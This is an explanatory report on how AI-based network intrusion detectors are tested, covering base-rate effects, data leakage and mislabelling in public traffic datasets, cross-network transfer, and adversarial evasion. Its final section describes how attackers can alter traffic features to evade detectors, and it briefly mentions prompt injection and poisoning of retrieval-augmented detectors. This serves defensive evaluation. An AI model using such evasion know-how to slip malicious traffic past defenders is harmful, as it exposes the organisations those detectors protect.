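# Standard testing, validation and verification of AI used in network security

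## What AI does in network security and what it means to test it

Network security is the practice of protecting an organisation's computers, and the connections between them, from intruders. Much of it involves watching traffic. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software or hardware that monitors a network or a computer and raises an alert on suspected malicious activity. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the idea of intrusion detection to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson, who proposed searching computer logs for use at odd hours or in abnormal amounts. Many systems rely on signatures, which are patterns of known attacks written in advance by engineers. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), signature matching is highly precise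 on known attacks but fails entirely against new variants. Machine learning can catch some attacks that signatures miss.

Three kinds of AI now do this work. A classifier learns from past traffic that people have labelled benign or malicious, and sorts new traffic into the same categories. It usually works on flows, which are summary records of one exchange between two machines, with details such as packet counts, sizes, flags and timing. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary traffic looks like and flags departures from it. It needs no examples of attacks, but a new backup job can trigger it as easily as an intruder can. The newest kind is the language-model agent, a text-generating model with access to tools for searching logs, looking up an address or blocking a connection. It often starts with an alert from another component and triages it, which means judging whether it deserves attention.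 Some agents then act on the alert. The *Issue Brief* on cyber defence from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes predictive machine learning as decades old in network traffic analysis, and lists quick incident summaries and faster response among the newer uses of general-purpose models.

### From packet to response

Suppose a hospital's payroll computer opens an encrypted connection to an unfamiliar server abroad at two in the morning and sends it 40 megabytes. The data travel as packets, small blocks that each carry a header with addresses and a size. A sensor on the hospital's network reads the headers and groups the packets into one flow record. The record shows that the computer sent 30,000 packets and received 8,000 in six minutes, but not what the packets contained. Software then converts the record into features, the numbers a model takes as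 input, such as the average packet size, the ratio of data sent to data received and the time between packets. A classifier uses these features to compute a score, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. An anomaly detector would instead compute how much the flow differs from that computer's usual traffic. The hospital has set its threshold at 0.9, so the flow becomes an alert.

The next step is triage, in which an analyst or an agent finds out which program opened the connection, whether the hospital does business with anyone at that address, and whether somebody scheduled a backup for that night, none of which the flow record shows. The analyst or agent then either closes the alert as harmless or passes it on to response, where a person or an automated agent disconnects the computer from the network, blocks the address or calls a colleague.

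Each step can fail on its own. A busy sensor can drop packets, or a timeout can split one long connection into several records that each look harmless. A test that runs a classifier on a file of ready-made features starts after the sensor and stops before triage, so it doesn't measure either.

An error can also do more harm when the AI is able to act on it. A false alert takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but the same alert could stop the hospital's wages if it goes to an agent with authority to block. In the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), the proceedings of a US expert workshop, David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory proposed that a machine decide when confidence in it is high and the consequences are minor, a human decide when confidence is low and the consequences are serious, and the two decide together in between. Applying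 that rule requires testing to establish how much confidence the machine warrants.

### Testing, verification, validation and assurance

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. An engineer testing the hospital's classifier might replay 100,000 flows with known labels and count its mistakes.

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. The hospital's specification might require the classifier to score every flow within 50 milliseconds, to flag at least 95% of the attacks in an agreed test set, and to flag no more than one benign flow in a thousand. Testing is one way to verify such requirements, and mathematical proof is another for some properties.

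Validation means showing that a system serves its intended purpose in the setting where it will be used. The hospital wants its few analysts to find intruders in its own traffic in time to respond. A classifier can meet the entire specification above and still be useless to them, because the specification doesn't limit the number of daily alerts.

In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between verification, which checks that developers built the system correctly, and validation, which checks that it solves the right problem for the user. They apply both terms to data as well. Validating a set of flows means checking that it is the right traffic to learn from, and verifying it means checking that its counts and labels are correct.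 These checks matter because a learned model gets its behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Adel and colleagues add that testing a model also differs from testing ordinary software because a model can adapt to new data, so its response to the same input may change over time. A test result therefore applies only to one version of a model, trained on one set of data.

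Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, based on evidence such as tests, proofs and records of use. For the hospital, the property might be that, on present traffic, the system flags nine in ten thefts of more than 10 megabytes and raises no more than 50 false alerts a day. A good score on a public collection of recorded traffic supports that claim only if the hospital's traffic resembles the recording, and somebody has to argue that it does. The US standards institute NIST uses the umbrella term TEVV for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, but standards bodies define the individual terms differently.

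### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks. An evaluator computes recall from attacks alone and the false-positive rate from benign items alone, so neither depends on how common attacks are. Precision does depend on how common they are, and it affects how much of an analyst's day goes to false alarms.

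If a network carries 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a day's traffic divides as follows, with false alerts rounded to the nearest whole flow.

| | Malicious flows | Benign flows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 10,000 | 10,099 |
| No alert | 1 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

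Precision is 99 divided by 10,099, or about 1%. At five minutes an alert, checking the day's alerts would take more than a hundred analysts a full shift, nearly all of it spent on harmless traffic. Accuracy, the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly, doesn't reveal this problem because it is still 99.9%, and it would be even higher, at 99.999%, for a detector that never raised an alert.

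The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Write *p* for the base rate, the share of traffic that is malicious, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = *r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

With *p* at one in 100,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising recall to 100% adds one true alert a day and leaves precision at 1%. For half of all alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one benign flow in 100,000.

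Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, described this problem for intrusion detection in 1999 and in a journal version the next year, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is people's tendency to ignore the base rate when making such estimates. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, including two intrusions of ten records each. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them hostile. Even with perfect recall, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 yields 100 false alarms and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. At one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real. Axelsson said the rates per event were assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot, as long as attacks stay rare.

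The argument also depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands in attacks that misuse a computer's own legitimate tools. In a trial, the detector produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, and they traced the excess to the base rate. They still advised against tuning it much further, because a stricter detector misses more attacks, and preferred to have analysts sift the alerts. That works if an organisation has enough analysts and they keep checking the alerts. At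 the 1% precision of the example above, they seem more likely to lose faith in the alerts, as Axelsson feared.

Readers often cannot do this arithmetic from published results. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in every one. One pitfall they describe is choosing an unsuitable performance measure. Researchers often report a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Arp and colleagues drew one for an artificial data set with a class ratio of 1 to 100, and it looked excellent, but the plot of precision against recall for the same scores showed a detector too imprecise for many security uses. Attacks in the example above are a thousand times rarer than in that data set. *Base-Rate Fallacy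 Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds that researchers still lack a clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate is, and calls for them to study false positives as closely as successful detections. A bare percentage also leaves out the unit, and a rate of 0.1% per flow implies a very different workload from a rate of 0.1% per machine per day.

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* cites the large number of false alarms as a reason to move to detectors that look up reference material and reason about it. A language-model agent could help at the triage stage. If it closed 99% of the 10,000 false alerts and wrongly closed four of the 99 real ones, analysts would receive 95 real alerts and 100 false ones. False alerts would still slightly outnumber real ones because attacks are so rare. The agent is also a second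 detector with its own error rates, and the benign flows it receives are those the first detector flagged as attacks, so its score on ordinary benign traffic would be a poor guide to how many it can dismiss.

### What sets this domain apart

Rare positives also trouble medical screening, and Axelsson's introductory example was a test for a disease, but network attackers can study a detector and adapt to it. Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology told the National Academies workshop how an attacker can send trial packets to a network, use the ones that get through to work out what the detector accepts, and then add noise to an attack until it resembles accepted traffic. Lee's team had defeated a detector for worms, programs that spread by themselves, by sending fake flows alongside the attack so that the detector learned from bad examples. A score on last year's attacks therefore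 measures performance against opponents who were not responding to this detector. To test it against attackers who are, an evaluator has to play the attacker and decide how much that attacker knows and can change.

Traffic also differs between sites. A hospital's scanners send huge images at all hours, which would look like data theft in a law office. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson identified a closed-world assumption as the central weakness of learned anomaly detectors, meaning that designers treat the benchmark as if it contained everything the detector will meet. Arp and colleagues point out that a threshold researchers pick from a ROC curve on test data may also be hard to reproduce in practice, because real traffic is so diverse. Even at a single site, traffic and attacks change over time.

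Testing on real traffic from many places would be the obvious remedy, but organisations seldom release traffic records because these records show who communicates with whom. Researchers instead use synthetic or old public recordings, which can inflate scores. Real traffic, where available, also has to be labelled. Arp and colleagues write that reliable labels for network attacks typically do not exist, so researchers rely on rules of thumb and outside sources that may be wrong. If nobody noticed an attack, it is labelled benign, and when a detector catches it, the alert is counted as a false positive.

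### What experts found missing in 2019

Two US workshops discussed AI and cybersecurity in 2019, and much of what participants requested concerned evaluation. At the National Academies meeting in March, Alex Kantchelian of Google said the intrusion detection systems then in use were generally rule-based. Lee replied that industry lagged about ten years behind academic research. Martinez saw no useful metrics for a system's end-to-end robustness, and asked for agreed performance measures and more test data. Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain wanted metrics that would be meaningful against an adaptive adversary.

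Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa told the National Academies workshop that AI vendors, like software vendors long before them, had no useful product evaluations. Phil Venables of Goldman Sachs suggested that vendors publish something like a bill of materials listing the AI techniques in a product, so that customers could check what each technique contributes. He also asked for a common taxonomy, because participants were using words such as "explainability" in several senses. Una-May O'Reilly of MIT called secure and private data sharing a fundamental problem for the field.

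The other workshop met in June under a White House science council. Its summary report, NITRD's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), called for work on verifying the robustness of models and for a shared collection of systems, models and data sets for researchers to use in validation.

Some of these requests remained open seven years later. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna, found no widely accepted frameworks for evaluating what AI can do in cyber attack or defence. It also noted that generative models have no clear guarantees about their behaviour, and that when one runs as an agent, an error or an attacker's manipulation can spread through later automated steps. The 2019 discussions had barely touched on this difficulty.

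## Tests on recorded network traffic

Most published evidence about AI for intrusion detection comes from recorded traffic. A researcher downloads a public file of labelled flows, trains a classifier on part of it and counts its mistakes on the rest. Such a test needs few resources, anyone can repeat it, and it puts no working network at risk, so it would be an obvious first item in a testing standard. Scores above 99% are common, but *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) found that they can fall by almost half when the researcher divides the flows differently. The requirements in a standard should depend on the cause of this drop.

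### How a recording becomes a test

CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is one of the most widely used recordings. Its makers ran scripts on a small test network to imitate office workers and carry out attacks. They recorded 40 hours of traffic over five days, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). *Early-Stage Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports that Monday's traffic was all benign, while traffic from Tuesday to Friday also included attacks, with different attacks on different days. The attacks include password guessing, port scans (which probe a machine for open services) and denial-of-service (DoS) attacks (which flood a server with requests until it can't answer). A program called CICFlowMeter turned the packets into flow records with about 80 features each.

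Every flow also needs a label. The makers of a test network know which machine attacked which, and when, so they can label flows by address and time. This method can mislabel flows when the attacking machine also produces ordinary traffic. *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, examined seven public data sets and found labelling faults in several. In ToN_IoT, a recording of a network with internet-connected sensors, 55% of the working flows labelled as DoS were ordinary DNS lookups. In other data sets, flows carried an attack's label even though the attacker's program had tried a closed port and nothing had happened.

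To run the test, the researcher usually shuffles the flows and assigns, say, 70% to training and 30% to testing, with the same share of each class on both sides. The result is often a single F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector has an F1 of 1 only if it makes no mistakes. One with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.64.

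### Why a random split leaks

An attack campaign is one run of an attack from start to finish. For example, a program might try 5,000 passwords on a server, each over a new connection. The resulting 5,000 flows have almost the same size, length and timing. A random split puts about 3,500 of them in the training data and 1,500 in the test data, and a classifier that has memorised the 3,500 will recognise the rest. Its score then measures only its ability to recognise this program attacking this server on one afternoon, and the hospital in the earlier example needs to know much more than that. This problem is called leakage, which means that the test data carry information that is also in the training data.

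The repetition can be extreme. In the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, Campos counts 230,869 flows of port scanning and infiltration, in which an intruder explores a network from inside. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) also starts from corrected data, but has only 7,695 port-scan flows left after removing exact copies and flows with contradictory labels. Deleting exact copies doesn't stop the leak, because the remaining flows can still be very similar. Almost all the DoS flows remain after the same cleaning, yet Flood found that 97% of the DoS flows in CIC-IDS2017 received responses within 1% of 11,595 bytes, because every attack requested the same web page.

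*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) isolates the effect of the train-test split by keeping the model and features the same. The model caught 93.5% of attacks under a random split, but 80.6% when all the flows from each capture file were kept together in either the training set or the test set. Its F1, averaged over the classes, hardly changed because the random split also produced more false alarms, so F1 alone would not have revealed the leak. When the features included the calendar time of each flow, recall exceeded 99% under both splits, because the attacks happened at particular times that the model could learn.

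Flood found the same shortcut in a published experiment with CADE, a system meant to recognise traffic unlike anything in its training data. On CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CIC-IDS2017, removing the date and time of day from the features cut CADE's F1 score for one kind of password guessing from 0.87 to 0.12.

Information can also leak from the test data before training, for example when a researcher chooses features by looking at the test data or fills in missing values with an average computed over the whole file. Arp and colleagues use the term "data snooping" for any use of information that would not be available in practice, and found it at least partly present in 73% of the papers they reviewed.

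### Holding out whole campaigns

Campos, at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, used four data sets. UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales, has 2.5 million flows in ten classes. CIC-IDS2017 has 2.8 million flows, and CIC-IDS2018, recorded on a larger cloud network, has 16 million. The fourth is CNS-IDS2017, a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 that Liu and colleagues built from the raw packets in 2022.

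Campos began by reproducing earlier work with random splits. A random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, reached an F1 of 0.997 in separating attacks from benign traffic on CIC-IDS2017. Elmrabit and colleagues had published the same figure in 2020.

The stricter test is to train the model on all campaigns but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each campaign. Public data sets don't mark where campaigns begin and end, so Campos approximated some of them by day. In this test, the random forest's F1 on CIC-IDS2017 was at most 0.519. The best model of any type was XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Its F1 was 0.596, and it missed more than half of the attack flows. When the models also had to identify the type of attack, the best F1 was 0.506. One of the models whose results Campos plots recognised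 no infiltration flows and only 0.5% of the password guessing.

The same procedure gave a very different result on the corrected data, where XGBoost reached an F1 of 0.949, with a recall of 91.2% and a precision of 98.9%.

On UNSW-NB15, the random forest and XGBoost did well on the binary task but badly on the task with all ten classes. Campos measured balanced accuracy on this dataset, the average of the recall on each class, so a class of 174 flows counts as much as one of two million. The random forest scored 99.3% on the binary task and 38.2% with ten classes, while XGBoost scored 96.9% and 25.4%.

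### Testing on a second network

A detector sold to many customers has to work on networks it has never seen. Campos tested this by training on CIC-IDS2017 and testing on CIC-IDS2018, then the reverse. Both datasets contain similar attacks, made with largely the same tools. The table gives the best binary F1 in each test across the settings Campos reports.

| Test by Campos | Random forest | XGBoost |
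|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random 70/30 split | 0.997 | not reported |
| CIC-IDS2017, campaigns held out | 0.519 | 0.596 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, campaigns held out | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| CIC-IDS2018, campaigns held out | 0.767 | 0.580 |
| Trained on 2017, tested on 2018 | 0.776 | 0.381 |
| Trained on 2018, tested on 2017 | 0.459 | 0.274 |

XGBoost performed much worse when it was trained on either network and tested on the other. The random forest did about as well on CIC-IDS2018 after training on the other network as after training on other CIC-IDS2018 campaigns. For the random forest, changing networks therefore added little to the loss caused by campaigns missing from the training data.

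Precision exaggerates the difference between the two directions because it rises with the share of attacks in the test data. The random forest's precision was 90% when it was trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on CIC-IDS2018, and 54% in the other direction, which Campos treats as a sign of unstable transfer. But attacks make up 58% of the flows in Campos's version of CIC-IDS2018 and only 20% of those in CIC-IDS2017. The published recall and balanced accuracy imply false-positive rates of about 11% and 8.5% respectively, so the forest raised fewer false alarms per benign flow in the direction with the worse precision. Both rates are far too high for use, since even at 8.5%, about one benign flow in twelve sets off an alert.

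When the task was to identify the type of attack, the best F1 score was 0.392 for training on the 2017 data and testing on the 2018 data, and 0.813 for the reverse. The model that scored 0.813 had a balanced accuracy of only 28.6%, because it classified the common classes correctly but got most of the others wrong.

Other researchers found similar losses. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which four classifiers were nearly perfect on one company network's data but no better than chance on three variants of it. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was the best model when trained and tested on the same data set, whether UNSW-NB15 or ToN_IoT, but its performance dropped sharply when it was trained on either one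 and tested on the other. The two data sets share only seven features, so the models also had much less information in the transfer tests. A fair transfer test would first measure how well each model performs on the network it was trained on, using only the shared features.

In an example from Flood, a model can identify one DoS tool, Hulk, almost perfectly in CIC-IDS2018 from a single feature, the amount of data that the sender's machine is initially prepared to receive. CIC-IDS2017 includes the same tool and feature, but a model using that feature alone caught no Hulk flows there. The feature has nothing to do with how the attack works. Flood later improved transfer between datasets by adding knowledge of how attacks work to the training as formal specifications.

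### What caused the fall

Campos attributes near-perfect published results largely to flawed evaluation, "most notably information leakage". Leakage is certainly part of the explanation, but the corrected data make it hard to believe that it is the largest part. Campos held out whole campaigns in both versions of CIC-IDS2017, giving the same protection against leakage, yet the random forest scored 0.519 on the original version and 0.905 on the corrected one. If leakage alone had produced the initial score of 0.997, correcting the records could not have restored most of the loss.

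The records did need repair. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports that CICFlowMeter miscalculated features, misidentified protocols and, because of a timing flaw, ended some connections in the wrong place. Such errors may do little harm under a random split, because the same faulty pattern appears with the same wrong label in both the training and test sets, so the model can memorise it. The model can't do this when the attack campaign is missing from the training data. If so, leakage under a random split would hide how bad the records are.

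We can't tell how much each contributed, because several things changed at once. The corrected data have more features, keep only attacks that succeeded, and divide scanning and infiltration into three campaigns instead of two. Campos gives no random-split score for the corrected data, which would have shown how much leakage remains after the repair. The models also differed. Campos used default settings and all the benign training flows in the random-split tests, but limited the depth of the trees and discarded part of the benign training data in the campaign tests. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, only the split changed, and recall changed by 5 to 14 points on the feature sets without timestamps. That experiment used other data, but it measures the effect of the split more directly, and the effect is far smaller than a fall from 0.997 to 0.519.

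Attack tools absent from the training data are another cause. All the DoS attacks in CIC-IDS2017 took place on one day, with five tools. Campos merged them into one class and counted each tool as a campaign, so holding out a campaign means holding out a tool. The merged password-guessing class has two campaigns, one against SSH (a remote login protocol) and one against FTP (a file transfer protocol), so the model was trained on one and tested on the other. Campos argues that flow records don't preserve the differences between tools. If so, a model trained on one kind of password guessing should have recognised the other, but it recognised only 0.5%. Campos describes excluding attack types with a single campaign only from the tests with several classes, so the binary scores probably include attack types that were absent from training.

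It is reasonable to expect a detector to catch new attack tools, since attackers change tools. But this is harder than recognising a new run of a familiar tool, and readers can't tell from a single score covering both tasks which one the detector fails at.

UNSW-NB15 helps to separate the causes, because every class occurs in all four of the groups that Campos held out in turn, so no attack type was missing from training. The binary score stayed high, but the random forest did poorly on rare classes. Benign traffic and the Generic class make up 96% of the flows. A model that classified only those two correctly would have a recall of 96% when weighted by class size, but a balanced accuracy of 20%. The random forest's weighted recall was 80.5%, so much of the apparent drop to 38.2% comes from switching to balanced accuracy.

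Flood found that many flows in the Exploits, Shellcode and Reconnaissance classes appear to be identical, so rarity isn't the whole explanation there either. A model can't tell apart identical flows with different labels, however much training data it has. The Generic class, which the models recognised well, consists mostly of name lookups.

Campos also trained expert models, each to detect one type of attack and classify everything else as harmless. On CIC-IDS2018, an expert model raised recall on DDoS (DoS from many machines at once) from 0.2% to 68.4%, but half of its alerts were false.

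### How little the recordings demand

Researchers have long doubted these tests. In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, whose closed-world criticism came up earlier, asked why machine learning was so rare in working intrusion detection when it had succeeded in so many other fields. They pointed to the variety of real traffic, the high cost of errors and the difficulty of turning a report of unusual traffic into something an analyst can act on. They also thought a sound evaluation was often harder to devise than the detector. Ten years later Arp and colleagues described ten pitfalls, including sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem. They found sampling bias at least partly present in 90% of the papers they reviewed. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading their list before designing an experiment.

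An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows that poor data can make an attack unrealistically easy to detect. They tested Kitsune, a detector that computes 115 features for each packet and uses a dozen small neural networks, plus another that combines their output. Its developers had tested it on a recording of Mirai, malicious software that takes over household devices, spreading through a small wireless network. On this recording, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a rule that counts the packets in each ten-second window and raises an alert if the count is outside the usual range. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets and the rule caught 99.6%. All benign activity in the recording seems to stop when the attack begins, and the packet rate changes so much that counting is enough. Arp and colleagues conclude that this recording can't justify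 a complicated detector, and that only a comparison with a simple one reveals this. They don't suggest that the rule would catch Mirai in a real network.

Flood's thesis extends this to the main public data sets. In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the time-to-live value together separate benign from malicious traffic with 98% accuracy. Time-to-live is a counter in each packet that limits how many network devices may forward it. Its starting value depends mainly on the sender's operating system, so a model may be recognising the machines in the test network rather than the attacks. This casts doubt on the 99.3% in Campos's binary test. Holding out campaigns doesn't help if every campaign has the same distinctive time-to-live value, and Campos's examples of removed features include one computed from time-to-live but not time-to-live itself.

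Flood also tried to measure how complex the data are. A neural network first compresses each record into 16 numbers. For every pair of these, Flood calculates *R*², the share of the variation in one that the other predicts, and joins them in a graph with weight 1 − *R*². If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, and *d* is 16, the complexity score is

SIC = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … ) / (*d* × (*d* − 1))

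The eigenvalues of a Laplacian add up to the total weight at all its nodes, so the score is the average of 1 − *R*² over all pairs. It is 0 if every number predicts every other perfectly and 1 if none predicts any other.

Images of handwritten digits from MNIST, which researchers consider an easy dataset, score between 0.23 and 0.59 depending on the digit. No attack class that Flood measured in CIC-IDS2017 scores above 0.043, and several score zero. Real traffic from a Japanese internet backbone mostly scores between 0.07 and 0.26. The comparison is rough because the backbone flows have different features and the score is sensitive to how the neural network used for compression is trained, but the attack classes still score well below both the digits and the backbone traffic.

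Flood tested whether low complexity scores simply reflect the repetitive nature of denial-of-service (DoS) attacks. The test used new DoS traffic, generated with 125 combinations of web-page size and connection speed. The new traffic's complexity was 0.141, within the range of the backbone traffic. A simple classifier that had a perfect F1 on one DoS class in CIC-IDS2017 scored 0.681 when Flood mixed the new attacks into the backbone recording. The makers of the older data sets could have set a harder test without inventing new attacks.

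### What a common protocol would have to fix

*GreenNIDS* (Popescu-Apreutesei and Necula, 2026) provides part of what a standard would need, a common record for experiments on flow data. Popescu-Apreutesei and Necula ran nine model configurations on twelve versions of public data sets, once with two classes and once with several, for a total of 216 runs. Each run is one row in a 96-column table covering the data version, settings, scores, training time, memory used and estimated energy use. Later readers can compare runs without searching each researcher's files, and can see which measurements are missing.

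The test has weaknesses that keeping a record doesn't fix. All 216 runs use the same random 80/20 split. The values used to fill gaps in the data come from a sample taken before the split, so test flows may have influenced them, as Popescu-Apreutesei and Necula acknowledge. No run tests a model on another network. A standard could adopt their record format, but it would also have to prescribe what goes into it.

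A standard test protocol would have to begin with the data and how they are split into training and test sets. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that papers using CIC-IDS2017 reported different numbers of flows per class, and some omitted classes altogether, so two scores reported on that data set may not be comparable. A protocol should name an exact version and publish which flows belong to which campaign, and testers should then keep each campaign entirely within either the training or the test set. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) adds precautions such as removing duplicates before splitting, fitting every preprocessing step on training data alone and leaving the test data untouched until the end. Testers should report separate scores for new runs of known tools and for entirely new tools.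 Where a data set has no record of its campaigns, Campos advises doubting the data set rather than loosening the test.

Test reports need to give recall separately for each class, along with the number of campaigns it was measured on. A hundred thousand flows from one campaign are little more than one observation of how well a detector handles that attack. The corrected CIC-IDS2017 dataset has 95,144 DDoS flows, all from one campaign, so even perfect recall on them would be weak evidence of how well the detector would handle another DDoS attack.

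The protocol also needs traffic from a second network that was not used for training or for choosing the threshold. Because ordinary traffic differs so much between sites, the false-positive rate on this network's benign traffic matters as much as recall on its attacks. Running a very simple detector on the same data, as Arp and colleagues did, would show whether the second recording is harder than the first.

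Finally, testers have to calculate precision for a realistic attack rate. About a quarter of the flows in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 are malicious, and XGBoost's precision of 98.9% there implies a false-positive rate of roughly 0.3%. If only one flow in 100,000 were malicious, as in the earlier example, about three alerts in a thousand would be real. Testers can use the earlier formula to calculate precision for any attack rate, so they don't need a recording with so few attacks.

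Tests on recorded traffic need a lot of benign traffic. To be 95% confident that a detector's false-positive rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would have to see no false alarms in about 300,000 independent benign flows. Benign flows repeat one another, so the number needed in practice would be higher. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* uses 40,000 benign flows for testing, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 2.5 in 100,000.

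## Tests against an adversary who shapes the traffic

The people behind recorded attacks were not responding to the detector under test, so a standard also needs tests in which the evaluator plays the intruder. Most such tests for network detectors come from image recognition. Evaluators who apply them to traffic unchanged can find weaknesses that no intruder could exploit and miss real ones.

### From pixels to packets

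An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For an image, the evaluator sets a budget ε and may change every pixel by up to that amount. If *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one and *i* the number of a pixel, the rule is

max |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε

A search algorithm then looks for a change within the budget that flips the model's answer. Two common algorithms, FGSM and PGD, estimate how the score responds to each pixel and shift all the pixels accordingly. If ε is small, the altered image still shows the same object, and any combination of pixel values is a valid image.

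An evaluator who alters flow records has to check that a network could carry the changed traffic and that the traffic would still carry out the attack. In the earlier example, the hospital's payroll computer sent 40 megabytes in 30,000 packets, about 1,333 bytes each. An algorithm that treats features like pixels might halve the average packet size and leave everything else unchanged. That flow is impossible, because 30,000 packets of that size carry only 20 megabytes. To halve the packet size and still send 40 megabytes, an intruder would have to send 60,000 packets, which would probably also change the server's replies and the duration. The intruder could instead send half the data, but would then steal only half as much.

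Many published tests fail even simple checks. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attack algorithms against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an old benchmark. With the worst algorithm, 80.3% of the flows it produced broke basic rules, such as that a flow uses exactly one protocol and that its service exists under that protocol. Removing the invalid flows cut the measured severity of most attacks by between 52% and nearly 100%. The checks don't compare byte counts with packet counts, so the true share of impossible flows may be higher.

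*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that altered inputs clearly shifted a detector's scores while they existed only as numbers in memory. After the researchers saved the inputs as packet files and read the files back in, the scores returned almost to their original, malicious level.

### Changing numbers and changing traffic

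Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain this gap in general terms. They distinguish the feature space, which contains the numbers a model receives, from the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs or traffic. A function φ turns an object *z* into features *x*. It usually can't run backwards, because many different packet sequences produce the same averages and some sets of numbers correspond to no sequence at all. An attacker who wants to change the features by δ has to apply some real transformation *T*, and gets

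φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

The extra term η stands for side-effect features, the changes that come with making the object work. In the payroll example, δ is the smaller packet size and η includes the additional packets. Side effects can make an attack look more or less suspicious, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs such an attack to state four constraints. For traffic, these are the changes the attacker can make, the malicious function that must survive, how plausible the traffic must look to a person, and the filtering or clean-up it must withstand. They also prove that evasion with real inputs is possible only if evasion is possible in the feature space under the corresponding constraints. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce any permitted feature change, as with the pixels of an image.

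A successful feature-space attack on a network detector therefore needs to be confirmed with real packets. If an exhaustive search finds no such attack, real traffic can't evade the detector either, provided the search allows everything a real attacker could do. Pierazzi and colleagues tested their ideas on Android and generated thousands of malicious apps that evaded detection, each in minutes, so evasion is still practical under the constraints, though they make it harder to measure.

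### Which features an attacker controls

A test on flow records needs a rule about which numbers the attacker may change. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) divides features into three groups, assuming the attacker controls the computer that opens the connection.

| Group | Who determines the value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directly controllable | The attacker's computer alone | Number of packets sent, bytes sent, flags set by the sender |
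| Indirectly controllable | The attacker in part, through sustained behaviour | Connection rate, share of connections to one service |
| Uncontrollable | The other computer, the network or the monitor | Bytes returned, round-trip time |

In Li's version of CIC-IDS2018, 14 of 25 features are directly controllable, compared with 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022, a recording of household and industrial devices. In a companion paper, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), Li counts the time gaps between the attacker's own packets as directly controllable, but gaps measured over both directions as only indirectly controllable, because the server's replies affect them.

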